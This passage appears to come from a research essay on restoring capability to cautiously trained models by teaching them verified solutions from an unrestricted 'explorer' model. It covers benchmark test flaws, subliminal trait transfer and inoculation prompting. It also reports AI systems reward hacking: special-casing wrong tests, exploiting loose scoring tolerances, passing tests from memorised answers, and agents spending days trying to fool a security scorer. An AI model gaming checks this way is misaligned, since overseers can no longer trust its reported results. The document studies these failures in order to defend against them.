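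The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the original bug. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that a patch can therefore break behaviour those files do not cover and still pass. In one case, a geometry function wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates. A generated patch passed the tests but also removed the error for a point with a coordinate that really was imaginary, while the developers' patch kept it.

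*SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which such patches get through: coverage gaps, where the tests never run the relevant code, and semantic blind spots, where the tests run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right. The researchers wrote new tests for the code that had not been run. For the blind spots, they did on a small scale what an explorer would do, generating plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and then wrote tests to reject them.

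*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. This figure corresponds to the bad share of accepted patches, not to $f$, which can't be calculated without knowing how many patches failed the original tests. Assuming every rejection was right and the original tests had accepted every good patch, $f$ would be about 8% if 30% of all submissions had passed the original tests, and about 32% if 70% had. Either rate is far too high when good candidates are rare.

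However, some of the rejections may have been wrong. *SWE-ABS* reports that an inspection of its new tests before the main evaluation found 53 of the 500 problems with tests that depended on details of the developers' own patch. Those tests had to be revised or removed. Tests that demand a close match to one known solution will reject nearly every exploit, but also nearly every valid new solution. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* argues that anyone who strengthens a test suite should measure both how many invalid patches it catches and how many valid alternatives it accepts.

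### Test suites that reject correct code

OpenAI mostly found the opposite error in its own audits. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description for 59.4% of the problems.

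In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that was not in the description, so a model could fix the bug and still fail because it gave its function a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description did not include. One description covered a single flaw in a mathematical function, but the tests checked for three because the developers had fixed all three at once. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

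The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which a strong model often failed and where one would expect to find broken tests. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. The audit did not estimate how much wrong code the tests accept, so the figure does not mean that 59.4% of passing solutions are bad. In terms of the formula, the audit is evidence of a low $t$ but provides little evidence about $f$.

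Overly strict tests can still corrupt the accepted set, because a model may pass them using a memorized answer. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the problem's wording for some problems. If an explorer passes such tests from memory, its solutions will teach the cautious model details of one project's history instead of the skill the problem was supposed to require.

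OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. An automated filter first flagged 286 problems. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, classed 200 of the 731 as broken, while human engineers classed 249.

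This audit did look for tests that accept wrong code. Human reviewers chose low coverage, where an incomplete fix can pass, as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% in the agents' review, the largest disagreement between the two. These are shares of problems, not solutions, but they allow a rough estimate of $f$. If the tests for those problems accepted every bad solution, all other tests accepted none, and bad candidates were spread evenly over the benchmark, $f$ would be 9.4% or 4.1%. With $p=0.05$ and $t=0.9$, the good share of the accepted set would then be 34% or 54%. The true number of low-coverage problems could be higher, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a test that accepts wrong code produces no failure.

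Epoch AI, which runs its own evaluations, also labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. Tests may still work as verifiers. Developers wrote these ones to confirm particular fixes, not to stop models from finding ways to pass without a correct fix. Tests designed to prevent this should do better, but the audits suggest that writing them is likely to take a lot of expert time per problem, and that some flaws will be found only after models have exploited them.

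### Working and being acceptable

Even a perfect verifier of results would show only that a strategy works. During cautious training, the overseer also judges whether the strategy is acceptable, which can't be determined from a good result alone. In the loan experiment, a verifier that compared decisions with the correct labels would have accepted nearly everything the ordinary agent did, even though the agent was discriminating by nationality. Similarly, a program can pass every test and still copy its users' files to a stranger, and researchers can measure how much money a persuasive message raises without learning whether it deceived anyone.

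In mathematics, unlike in most domains, the two questions are nearly the same, because a proof has no side effects and an inelegant one does no harm. Much of the case for starting vetted reintroduction with mathematics rests on this, as well as on the quality of proof checkers.

Elsewhere, developers need a separate check on acceptability. I think this brings back only part of the original restriction, under which the overseer rejected whatever they didn't understand. The overseer now knows that the strategy works, has as much time as they like, and has a narrower question to answer. If developers can list what a strategy must not do (use nationality, open a network connection, say anything false), an overseer can often check the strategy against the list without understanding why it succeeds. Similarly, any spectator could have confirmed that AlphaGo's move 37 was legal, even while professionals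 doubted that it was good.

This fails when nobody can write the list, or when the harm could lie in the part of the plan that the overseer cannot follow. A business strategy that works for reasons its overseer doesn't understand may work because it misleads customers. The developer should probably keep such strategies out of the training set, and has to accept that some of the capability will not come back.

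### Correct answers that teach hacking

A solution can be correct and acceptable and still make a model worse, as the LessWrong experiment with perfectly labelled outcomes shows. The experiment gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems that each came with test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to write a special exception for the wrong one, which counted as a hack.

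The experimenters generated solutions under a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) that told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write such exceptions, and it hacked 28% of the time. They drew ten solutions per problem, kept honest ones, and removed any remaining hacks with the help of a language-model judge and by hand. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 examples. Hacking on new problems fell when the examples still included the system prompt, but when the experimenters removed the prompt, hacking rose well above its starting level, to nearly the rate they got from ordinary training on only hacks.

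The likely explanation is that the model discusses test cases in its reasoning. When the system prompt is present, it does so in response to an instruction. If the prompt is removed, the training examples teach the model to think about the tests without being told to, and a model that thinks about passing the tests will sometimes act on that thought.

In the comments, one reader suspected that the labels were imperfect, since a language model judge had done much of the labelling. Ariana Azarbal, who ran the experiment, replied that there were only 146 examples, so she had checked many herself and removed two or three hacks that the judge missed. She had also first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge. Another reader objected to the comparison with ordinary training on hacks, because that training kept the system prompt, which gives the model an excuse.

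The result also depends on the starting point. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini already hacked a great deal, and training on the same honest examples without the prompt reduced their hacking, though less than training with the prompt did. Because the examples came from a different model, this is evidence that something readable in the text had an effect. The experimenters did not train on the answers alone, so nobody knows how much of the effect would remain without the reasoning. They also say that swapping prompts is almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

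However, the swap does resemble vetted reintroduction. The explorer's solutions are shaped by strong pressure to pass a check, and the cautious model then learns from them without that pressure. Developers could remove the reasoning from the solutions or have another model rewrite it. In programming, this may lose little. But when the cautious model can't work out a strategy by itself, the reasoning may be most of what there is to learn.

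### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A filter that checks both answers and reasoning could still miss a trait that passes from a teacher model to a student without being visible in either. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model is told to love cats, for example, and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers. The experimenters discard any output that contains anything besides numbers and separators. A student model trained on the rest, without seeing the instruction, sometimes names the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

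*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) also summarises a theorem from the original paper. If teacher and student share a base model, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's output, whatever its subject, moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. Real training takes many larger steps, so the theorem helps explain the effect but doesn't predict its size.

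In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that telling the teacher to love an animal has nearly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to its internal activity, and that training gives the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student largely failed to pick up the preference. Different base models represent the same concept by different vectors, which would explain why the effect seldom crosses between them. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work found that the effect depends on rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different next tokens, and that hiding those positions from the student mostly removes it.

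The hacking that passed through number sequences in *Beyond Owls* involved training on the teacher's probabilities. Other experiments in the paper suggest that training on plain text makes such transfer harder but does not always prevent it. A teacher specially trained to count letters answered unrelated general questions, and a student trained on the text of those answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another teacher had learned to reply in French whenever a prompt mentioned a female name. Students trained on its plain number sequences followed this rule on up to 17% of such prompts, but this took 4.5 million sequences, fifty times as many as with probabilities. A third ability, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, did not pass through plain text at all.

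Nief and colleagues raise the main objection, that the effect is a fragile by-product of one training method. That method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. In their experiments, the effect peaked at a middle rank and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when the system prompt matched the one from training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

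This is good news for developers who can train all the weights. Blank and colleagues likewise saw subliminal learning only under low-rank training. But LoRA is common because it costs less. Nief and colleagues mostly studied fondness for animals in small open models, and they note that the effect is stronger and more consistent through OpenAI's training service, whose methods are not public. I would not assume that a tendency to hack behaves the same way as a fondness for animals.

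Using a different base model for the explorer looks like the better precaution. In *Beyond Owls*, a student from another model family scored 9.5% when given the letter-counting teacher's answers, against 9.3% for a control. Direct training on letter counting took the same student to 80.9%, so it could learn the skill. However, this precaution would rule out the best available explorer if that explorer shares the cautious model's base.

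Most defences require developers to know which trait they are looking for, but the one Egan and colleagues propose does not. They train copies of the same base model on several datasets from one teacher and compare how the weights change. A useful skill should appear strongly in some datasets and weakly in others, while a hidden trait should appear about equally in all. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and the matrix $S$ records how the changes vary between datasets, then the direction of $S^{-1}\bar\Delta$ favours changes that are consistent across datasets. Developers can amplify the change along that direction to see what it does, then remove it.

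The method recovered animal preferences without anyone specifying what to look for, but it assumes that the trait does not help with the tasks. Egan and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for the traits studied so far. It is less obviously reasonable for an explorer, which may have become more inclined to hack because hacking helped it pass.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

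Removing a prompt that encouraged hacking made honest examples harmful to train on. Inoculation prompting does roughly the reverse: it adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training examples and leaves it out afterwards. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen-2-7B, on programming solutions that all cheated by handling only the test case in the question. When the training prompts explicitly asked for code that worked only on that test case, the model cheated less on ordinary prompts and solved more problems than a model trained without the request. Two of the four requests they tried left the model better than it had been before training, presumably because it still learned some Python from the hacked examples.

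The idea is that when a request explains the behaviour, training is less likely to make it a habit. The method also worked in three other settings, against flattery, harassment and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. Requests that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

For vetted reintroduction, developers could attach to each demonstration an instruction describing the pressure the explorer was under, such as pressure to pass the check by any means. This seems to do little harm when the demonstrations are mostly sound. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when they used the method on clean data, although in one setting the model became worse at following instructions. They tested it only on supervised fine-tuning, which is the form of training that vetted reintroduction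 uses. *Countdown-Code* tested a version in reinforcement learning, where two models exploited a loophole almost 100% of the time with the instruction in place and almost never after it was removed.

An inoculated model can still hack when given the right prompt. Wichers and colleagues tested six models, and inoculation made two of them more willing to misbehave on request. The wording of the instruction can also matter a great deal. An instruction to "behave as if" a user's answer were correct reduced flattery, while "respond as if" worked much less well. Preliminary evidence suggests that the protection weakens with longer training.

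The most serious limitation of an explorer's demonstrations is that somebody has to describe the bad behaviour in advance. A general instruction to pass by any means might cover hacks nobody has thought of, but Wichers and colleagues found that more specific descriptions worked better in the restaurant reviews. The exploits that a good verifier misses are also likely to be the ones developers are least able to describe.

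## Restoring capability in mathematics, code and simulated science

Strong verifiers make lost capability easier to restore, but they also weaken the case for giving it up. If a proof checker almost never accepts a bad proof, a developer can train the main model against it with ordinary reinforcement learning and lose nothing. Outcome evaluations for formal proofs are about as reliable as any, whereas Farquhar and colleagues consider MONA most valuable when outcome evaluations are imperfect and developers do not trust their own judgement of intermediate steps.

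### Training directly or restoring afterwards

MONA might reduce capability only slightly in formal mathematics. It removes the reward for planning across steps, and Farquhar and colleagues advise making a step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. A proof checker can evaluate a whole proof, so if the model writes the proof in a single response, the checker's verdict can count as immediate reward. Training will then reinforce valid proofs even if no human understands them. This is looser than conservative oversight, since the overseer approves the result without following the argument.

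The loss returns when a proof takes many steps, for example when the model sets up a lemma whose use becomes clear only twenty steps later. For such cases there is a compromise, which Farquhar and colleagues call M-step myopia. The agent plans over the next $M$ steps and relies on approval for everything after them:

$$\pi(s_i)=\operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r^{I}(s_j,\pi(s_j))+r^{A}(s_{i+M+1},\pi(s_{i+M+1}))\Big]$$

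Rewards beyond the horizon have no influence, whereas ordinary discounting only shrinks them. A developer could choose a long horizon for proofs and a short one for everything else. The drawback is that rewards within the horizon also shape the agent's later actions, which in turn affect which current actions earn the most reward. Farquhar and colleagues say the result is hard to predict but probably more benign than full planning.

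Restricting a model first and restoring its capability later makes mistakes easier to undo. Suppose developers fine-tune the cautious model on 50,000 programs and later discover that a faulty test let through 400 bad ones. They can delete the 400 and repeat the fine-tuning from a saved copy of the cautious model. If they had used the same test to train the main model directly with reinforcement learning, the faulty rewards would have influenced it throughout the run. They would have to go back to a copy from before the model first exploited the fault, if they could work out when that was, and repeat the reinforcement learning.

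Direct training on proofs gives the main model a lot of practice at pursuing a result by whatever means succeed. That habit may carry over to its work outside mathematics, including in areas that have no verifier. Training it to copy finished proofs gives it less of this practice.

The main objections to having a student copy an explorer are that developers have to train two models and that copying may teach less than practice, because the student never sees what happens after its own mistakes. The explorer is also a capable model trained without restriction, so the danger moves to another model that somebody has to contain. Containment is easier in mathematics, where the explorer needs only a list of statements and a checker. A programming explorer needs somewhere to run its code, and it might use that freedom as the OpenAI agents did when they spent days trying to fool a security test's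 scorer.

For simulated science, Farquhar and colleagues are sceptical of having an overseer let the agent finish its plan in a simulator and base approval on the result. An agent trained this way has no incentive to exploit anything in the real world that the simulator leaves out, but they think the method gives up most of MONA's benefits, and that developers could just as well use ordinary reinforcement learning in the simulator. The same objection applies to vetted reintroduction if the final choice of which designs to teach is based on simulator results. Vetted reintroduction is more useful if the simulator only narrows the set of candidates and the final choice is based on expert judgement or physical tests.

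On balance, direct training seems better for formal proofs whose statements people have checked. Restoring capability after cautious training makes more sense for programs and designs, because flaws in the verifier tend to be discovered late and the most reliable checks are too slow to run inside a training loop.

### The loop for a formal proof

Suppose a developer has 2,000 formal statements that the cautious model cannot reliably prove. People have checked that each one has the intended meaning. The developer first sets aside 500 for the final test, so that neither the explorer nor the cautious model trains on them.

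The explorer then makes many attempts at each of the other 1,500. If each attempt has probability $q$ of proving a statement, the chance of at least one proof in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-q)^k$. With $q=0.01$, this is 47% for 64 attempts and 92% for 256. An explorer that usually fails at hard statements can therefore still prove them, provided that it is practical to run the checker on every attempt.

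The explorer can search directly in the formal language Lean, or write an ordinary mathematical argument and formalise it afterwards. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues try to get around language models' unreliability by having them generate formal proofs, and evaluate this approach on open problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the second route. A model found the arguments, which cost about $2,000 in tokens in total, humans prepared manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean.

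Checking a proof takes a little more than running Lean, because the language lets an author leave a gap with a placeholder or add an assumption as a new axiom. Both are useful while a proof is unfinished, but they would also be easy ways to cheat. The developer should have Lean list every axiom a proof depends on, and reject any proof that uses the placeholder or an unexpected axiom.

The next step is to remove duplicate proofs. The explorer might prove an easy statement 200 times and a hard one once. If all 201 proofs went into the training set, the easy statement would dominate it. Many of the 200 will differ only in variable names or in steps that do nothing, so the developer can standardise the names, delete those steps and compare which earlier results each proof uses. Keeping at most three or four distinct proofs of each statement still allows for unusual strategies. The developer should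 also remove statements that are close variants of the 500 in the final test.

Proofs found by a long search can be very hard to read. Rewriting them helps the people who inspect them and probably also the model that learns from them. Another model can split a proof into lemmas, name them sensibly and add explanations. The developer then has to run the checker again, since the rewriting may have broken the proof.

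The checker cannot confirm that the explanations match the formal proof. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, along with a Lean version. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does accurately reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. A student trained on such a paper would learn an argument that Lean had never checked. To limit this risk, developers could link each sentence of the explanation to a named lemma, or teach the formal proof alone.

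The cautious model then trains on the remaining proofs, ideally mixed with examples of things it already does well. The final test on the 500 reserved statements should record how often the model succeeds on the first attempt and what share of the statements it can prove at least once in, say, 256 attempts. If the first figure rises from 30% to 45% while the second stays at 50%, the model has become more reliable but has probably learned few new strategies. If the second figure also rises, to 62% for instance, the model can now prove statements that it couldn't prove before.

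### Programs and simulated designs

The same loop works for programs, but the check is weaker. The explorer writes solutions, and the developer runs them against tests the explorer has never seen, in an isolated environment that records any attempt to read other files or open a network connection. The developer should then run a second round of tests on the programs that passed, written to catch the exploits found in the first round.

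How similar two programs look is not a reliable guide to whether they use the same method. Comparing how their running times grow with the size of the input can help show whether they do. If doubling a list makes one sorting program take about twice as long and another four times as long, they almost certainly use different methods. Rewriting programs is fairly safe, because the developer can rerun all the tests on the tidied version and compare its outputs with the original's on thousands of random inputs. The developer can also use the rewrite to remove comments and reasoning about the tests.

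A simulated design, such as a bridge or a wing, needs more skeptical checking. The developer can repeat the simulation with a finer grid, different rounding, and slightly altered materials and loads. A design that works only at one exact setting is probably exploiting the simulator. Duplicates are usually small variations on one shape, so it makes sense to group designs by their dimensions and keep the best few from each group.

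Rewriting a design for readability means explaining why it works, and a good design can have a wrong explanation. The developer can partly test the explanation by removing the feature that supposedly matters and rerunning the simulation. If a bridge is supposedly strong because of a rib but is just as strong without it, that explanation should not go into the training set. The re-test should use new design problems and, for at least some of the results, a physical experiment.

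### Stored demonstrations and on-policy distillation

For a problem $x$ and an accepted solution made of tokens $y_1,\dots,y_L$, fine-tuning on stored demonstrations minimises

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log \pi_S(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_S$ is the probability the student gives to each token after reading the ones before it. The student always practises on the explorer's text. When it later makes a mistake of its own, it may find itself in a situation that no demonstration covered.

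On-policy distillation addresses this by letting the student write. The teacher writes nothing, and instead scores each token of the student's answer. In the common version, the score is

$$A_t=\log \pi_T(y_t\mid h_t)-\log \pi_S(y_t\mid h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the problem plus the student's text so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.3 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is about 0.7, and training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the score is about −3, and training makes it less likely. Students get feedback on every token, including those that follow their own mistakes.

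Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* that this makes the teacher a reward model. They studied small language models on competition mathematics. In a successful run, the student's accuracy on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition, rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%.

But the trained student's advantage over the untrained student shrank as both got more attempts. For every problem that only the trained student had solved in 256 attempts, the researchers gave the untrained student another 768 attempts and reviewed the solutions by hand. After this, there were no problems that only the trained student had validly solved. Training had raised the success rate on about nine in ten of the problems that the student could already solve, but it had not enabled the student to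 solve any new ones.

On-policy distillation could recover some forgone capability. Cautious training may leave a model able to find a good strategy once in a hundred attempts, and distillation could make that strategy routine. It is less promising for a strategy the model never tries, because the teacher can only score what the student writes. Cui and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on a teacher's own solutions extended the range of problems a student could solve. Those comparisons come from small models on mathematics, and failure in a limited number of attempts doesn't show that the untrained student would never have solved a problem.

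A second run, with Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, went badly wrong. The student was a smaller model that had not yet learned to answer questions in a consistent format. By the end, 99.4% of its answers hit the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. Only 2.1% of the teacher's own answers hit the limit, and none were severely repetitive. The training loss fell smoothly throughout, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the problem. Accuracy also rose, from 0.2% to 5.4%.

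The problem was visible before training began, when the researchers ranked the untrained student's answers by the teacher's scores. The highest-scoring answers were long, repetitive and almost all wrong. Such answers were rare at first, but training made them common because the teacher scored them highly. A teacher that writes good answers can evidently still score a weaker model's answers poorly.

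Two changes prevented or reversed the collapse. Excluding answers that hit the length limit from the training update let the student recover and raised average accuracy over four competitions from 10.2% to 13.2%, although only about a tenth of the sampled answers still contributed to learning. A student that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning never collapsed and reached 16.4%, but it was also a stronger model at the start. With a different teacher, Qwen3-8B, excluding the answers that hit the limit raised average accuracy by only half a percentage point and lowered accuracy on two of the four competitions.

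A more basic problem with using on-policy distillation for vetted reintroduction is that nothing checks the teacher's scores. If the teacher is an explorer that has learned to cheat, it may give cheating high scores, and the student would learn from them. Developers could run each of the student's answers through the verifier and exclude the failures, just as Cui and colleagues excluded overlong answers, but an exploit that passes the verifier would still get a high score. A sensible order would be to fine-tune on stored, checked demonstrations first, then use on-policy distillation only if the re-test shows that the student can use the new strategies but does so unreliably.

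### AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof shows that a model can learn a great deal from proofs checked only by software, in this case the proof checker Lean. Its developers had a language model translate about a million mathematics problems into tens of millions of formal statements. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each, and learned from every one that Lean verified. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. People translated the competition problems into Lean by hand, and the system took up to three days on some of them. On the hardest problems, it continued to train during the competition on variations of each problem.

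Mistranslated statements did much less harm here than they would in published mathematics, because a proof of the wrong statement can still be valid, and a model can learn valid reasoning from it. Statements used for training therefore don't have to match their intended meaning as closely as those used in the final test.

AlphaProof is evidence for direct training, because the same network searched for proofs and learned from them, and no cautious model copied its proofs. It supports the claim that search and checking can produce teachable strategies, but it does not show how many of those strategies would transfer to a second model.

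AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for programs. A user supplies a starting program and a scoring program. Language models propose changes, the scoring program rates the results, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best, which follows from a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969. Anyone can confirm the result by working through the algebra. Across more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about three-quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth.

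AlphaEvolve is a good example of the explorer and verifier, but it lacks the teaching step. The language models' weights did not change, and the discoveries existed only as programs. Its developers suggested teaching such results to the next generation of base models as a natural next step.

The search could exploit even these scoring programs. When Terence Tao and three other mathematicians used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, they found that it readily exploited flaws in their scoring programs, such as loose numerical tolerances. Exact arithmetic removes that loophole. In mathematics, people can often repair a scoring program once they have seen the exploit, because they know precisely what the program should measure.

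### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased internal model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Most results came from one fixed procedure, but the exceptions include two of the most prominent, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and on a case of the Hodge conjecture.

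These figures do not show what share of the model's attempts were good. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that the company published only the results it judged significant enough, and a family can contain several results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that OpenAI should also publish the problems its model failed to solve.

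About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 results have a formal check and 216 do not. Those with a check must still be examined for whether the formal statement matches the paper's claim and whether the result is new. The ten results OpenAI had released in August all had Lean certificates, but Scientific American reported experts' complaints that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Missing citations matter less for teaching a model than for scholarship, since a proof that is new to the cautious model is useful whoever thought of it first.

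The results without a formal check depend on human readers, who soon found errors. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three papers within 24 hours. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* traces the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

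Those 17 papers are about 2.4% of the release. The share with problems is at least that high, because readers could not have worked through hundreds of papers in so short a time. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Readers disagreed about the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he had looked at were better than others at citing people's work.

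A developer choosing demonstrations from this release would have to decide whether to include the unformalised results. If a tenth of the 216 were seriously wrong, including them all would add about 194 good results and 22 bad ones, so roughly 6% of the full set would be bad. That would probably do a model little harm if the errors were accidental. It would be more worrying if the explorer had learned to write proofs that look convincing to a judge, because the bad examples would then teach the student to do the same. Waiting for the further formalisations OpenAI has promised would be safer than guessing which kind of error the results contain.

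Human experts are slow to check long proofs, even when they are willing. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework physicists use to describe the universe, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that a committee of five physicists is deciding what to do with it and wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. A committee like this could contribute only a handful of demonstrations a year.

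The release is strong evidence that an unrestricted model can find results that people had missed, and that a checker can confirm many of them. It provides no evidence about whether a second model can learn from the manuscripts, because OpenAI has not described training one on them.

### From the simulator to the physical world

Gains made in a simulator can carry over to a physical machine. In 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne reported on a controller for a tokamak, a nuclear fusion device that uses magnetic fields to hold extremely hot plasma in place. The researchers trained the controller by reinforcement learning entirely in a simulator. It then ran the real machine's 19 magnetic coils without further training and held the plasma in several shapes. In one experiment, it maintained two separate plasmas in the vessel at once.

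To prepare for the simulator's errors, the team randomly varied physical quantities they could not measure precisely during training, so the controller could not rely on any exact value. They also discouraged it from entering conditions that the simulator was known to model poorly. An explorer usually tends to enter such conditions, because a simulator's mistakes are most likely to look like discoveries in unexplored conditions.

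An attempt to discover new materials went less well. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that the A-Lab, a laboratory run by robots, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The targets came from quantum-mechanical calculations that predicted they would be stable. Software then identified each product from its X-ray diffraction pattern, which shows how the material scatters X-rays.

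Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the products in 2024 and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. The calculations placed each element in its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real materials, elements often share positions at random, and many of the supposedly new compounds were probably known materials with this kind of disorder. Palgrave, Schoop and colleagues also judged the automated X-ray analysis too unreliable to distinguish ordered materials from disordered ones. The A-Lab team defended its work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do.

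The A-Lab's second verifier, a physical diffraction test, depended on the first. The predicted compounds had never been made, so there were no measured diffraction patterns for them, and the software compared the products with patterns calculated from the predicted structures. If the prediction left out disorder, the reference pattern did too. It would have been more useful to have a chemist start from the product and ask which known material it might be.

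The design that scores best in a simulator will probably be worse than its score suggests, even when the simulator's errors are random and unbiased. Suppose the true quality of designs is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the simulator adds an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. The best-scoring of 1,000 designs will on average appear about 4.6 units better than the typical design, but only about 2.3 units of that advantage are real. The rest is simulator error, because the top-scoring design is usually one that the simulator overrated. If the simulator occasionally makes very large errors, the best-scoring design may be no better than average.

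The chosen design is still good in the first case, so a gain that shrinks outside the simulator is no reason to give up on the approach. It does mean developers should not calculate the recovery fraction from simulated scores. They could build a random sample of the accepted designs instead. If all 20 designs in a sample work, developers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 14% of the accepted set would fail. That might be good enough for teaching, but not for using a design that has not been built.

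### The cost of relearning

Teaching a model one thing can make it worse at another, even when only correct answers are rewarded. In *ReSI-Math*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models, which read both text and images, on one mathematics problem at a time. They looked for problems that a model solved unreliably but could solve by combining parts of its own earlier attempts. In the largest model, Qwen3-VL-8B, combining a correct attempt with a failed one gave 272 correct solutions in 621 tries.

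*ReSI-Math* had the model make fresh attempts at the original problem and rewarded correct answers, rather than training it on those solutions. Its results are therefore evidence about reinforcement learning, not fine-tuning on demonstrations. Three rounds, each on a different problem, raised the model's average on two mathematics benchmarks from 78.71 to 80.16.

The model solved the first problem in 16 of 16 attempts after the first round, but in only 8 after the second and 11 after the third. The researchers then trained it on that problem again, and after 200 steps it was back to 16 of 16. Over the same steps, its correct attempts on four related problems that it had mastered fell from 64 out of 64 to 23. Its benchmark average fell to 78.47, slightly below its level before any of the training.

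Most of the loss came within the first 25 steps. By then, the four mastered problems had fallen to 22 of 64, while the problem being trained on stood at 10 of 16, one below its starting level. Stopping as soon as that problem improved would therefore not have avoided the loss.

Other models behaved differently. The smallest, with 2 billion parameters, still solved its first problem in 16 of 16 attempts after both later rounds. In the middle-sized model, training on the second problem reduced success on that problem from 10 of 16 attempts to none. Training on a single problem for hundreds of steps is also an extreme case, and training on varied demonstrations mixed with familiar material should do less damage to existing abilities. *ReSI-Math* did not test demonstrations, however, so the size of the difference is unknown.

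The recovery fraction would not have shown this damage if the developer had calculated it only for the problem in training. Relearning brought that problem from 11 of 16 correct back to its earlier 16, a recovery fraction of 1, while the model lost 41 of 64 correct attempts on problems it had already mastered. Developers therefore need to include mastered problems in the re-test and run a small version of it every few dozen steps during fine-tuning, so that they can return to an earlier copy of the model if its old skills start to decline.

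## Whether gains in checked domains spread to open-ended ones

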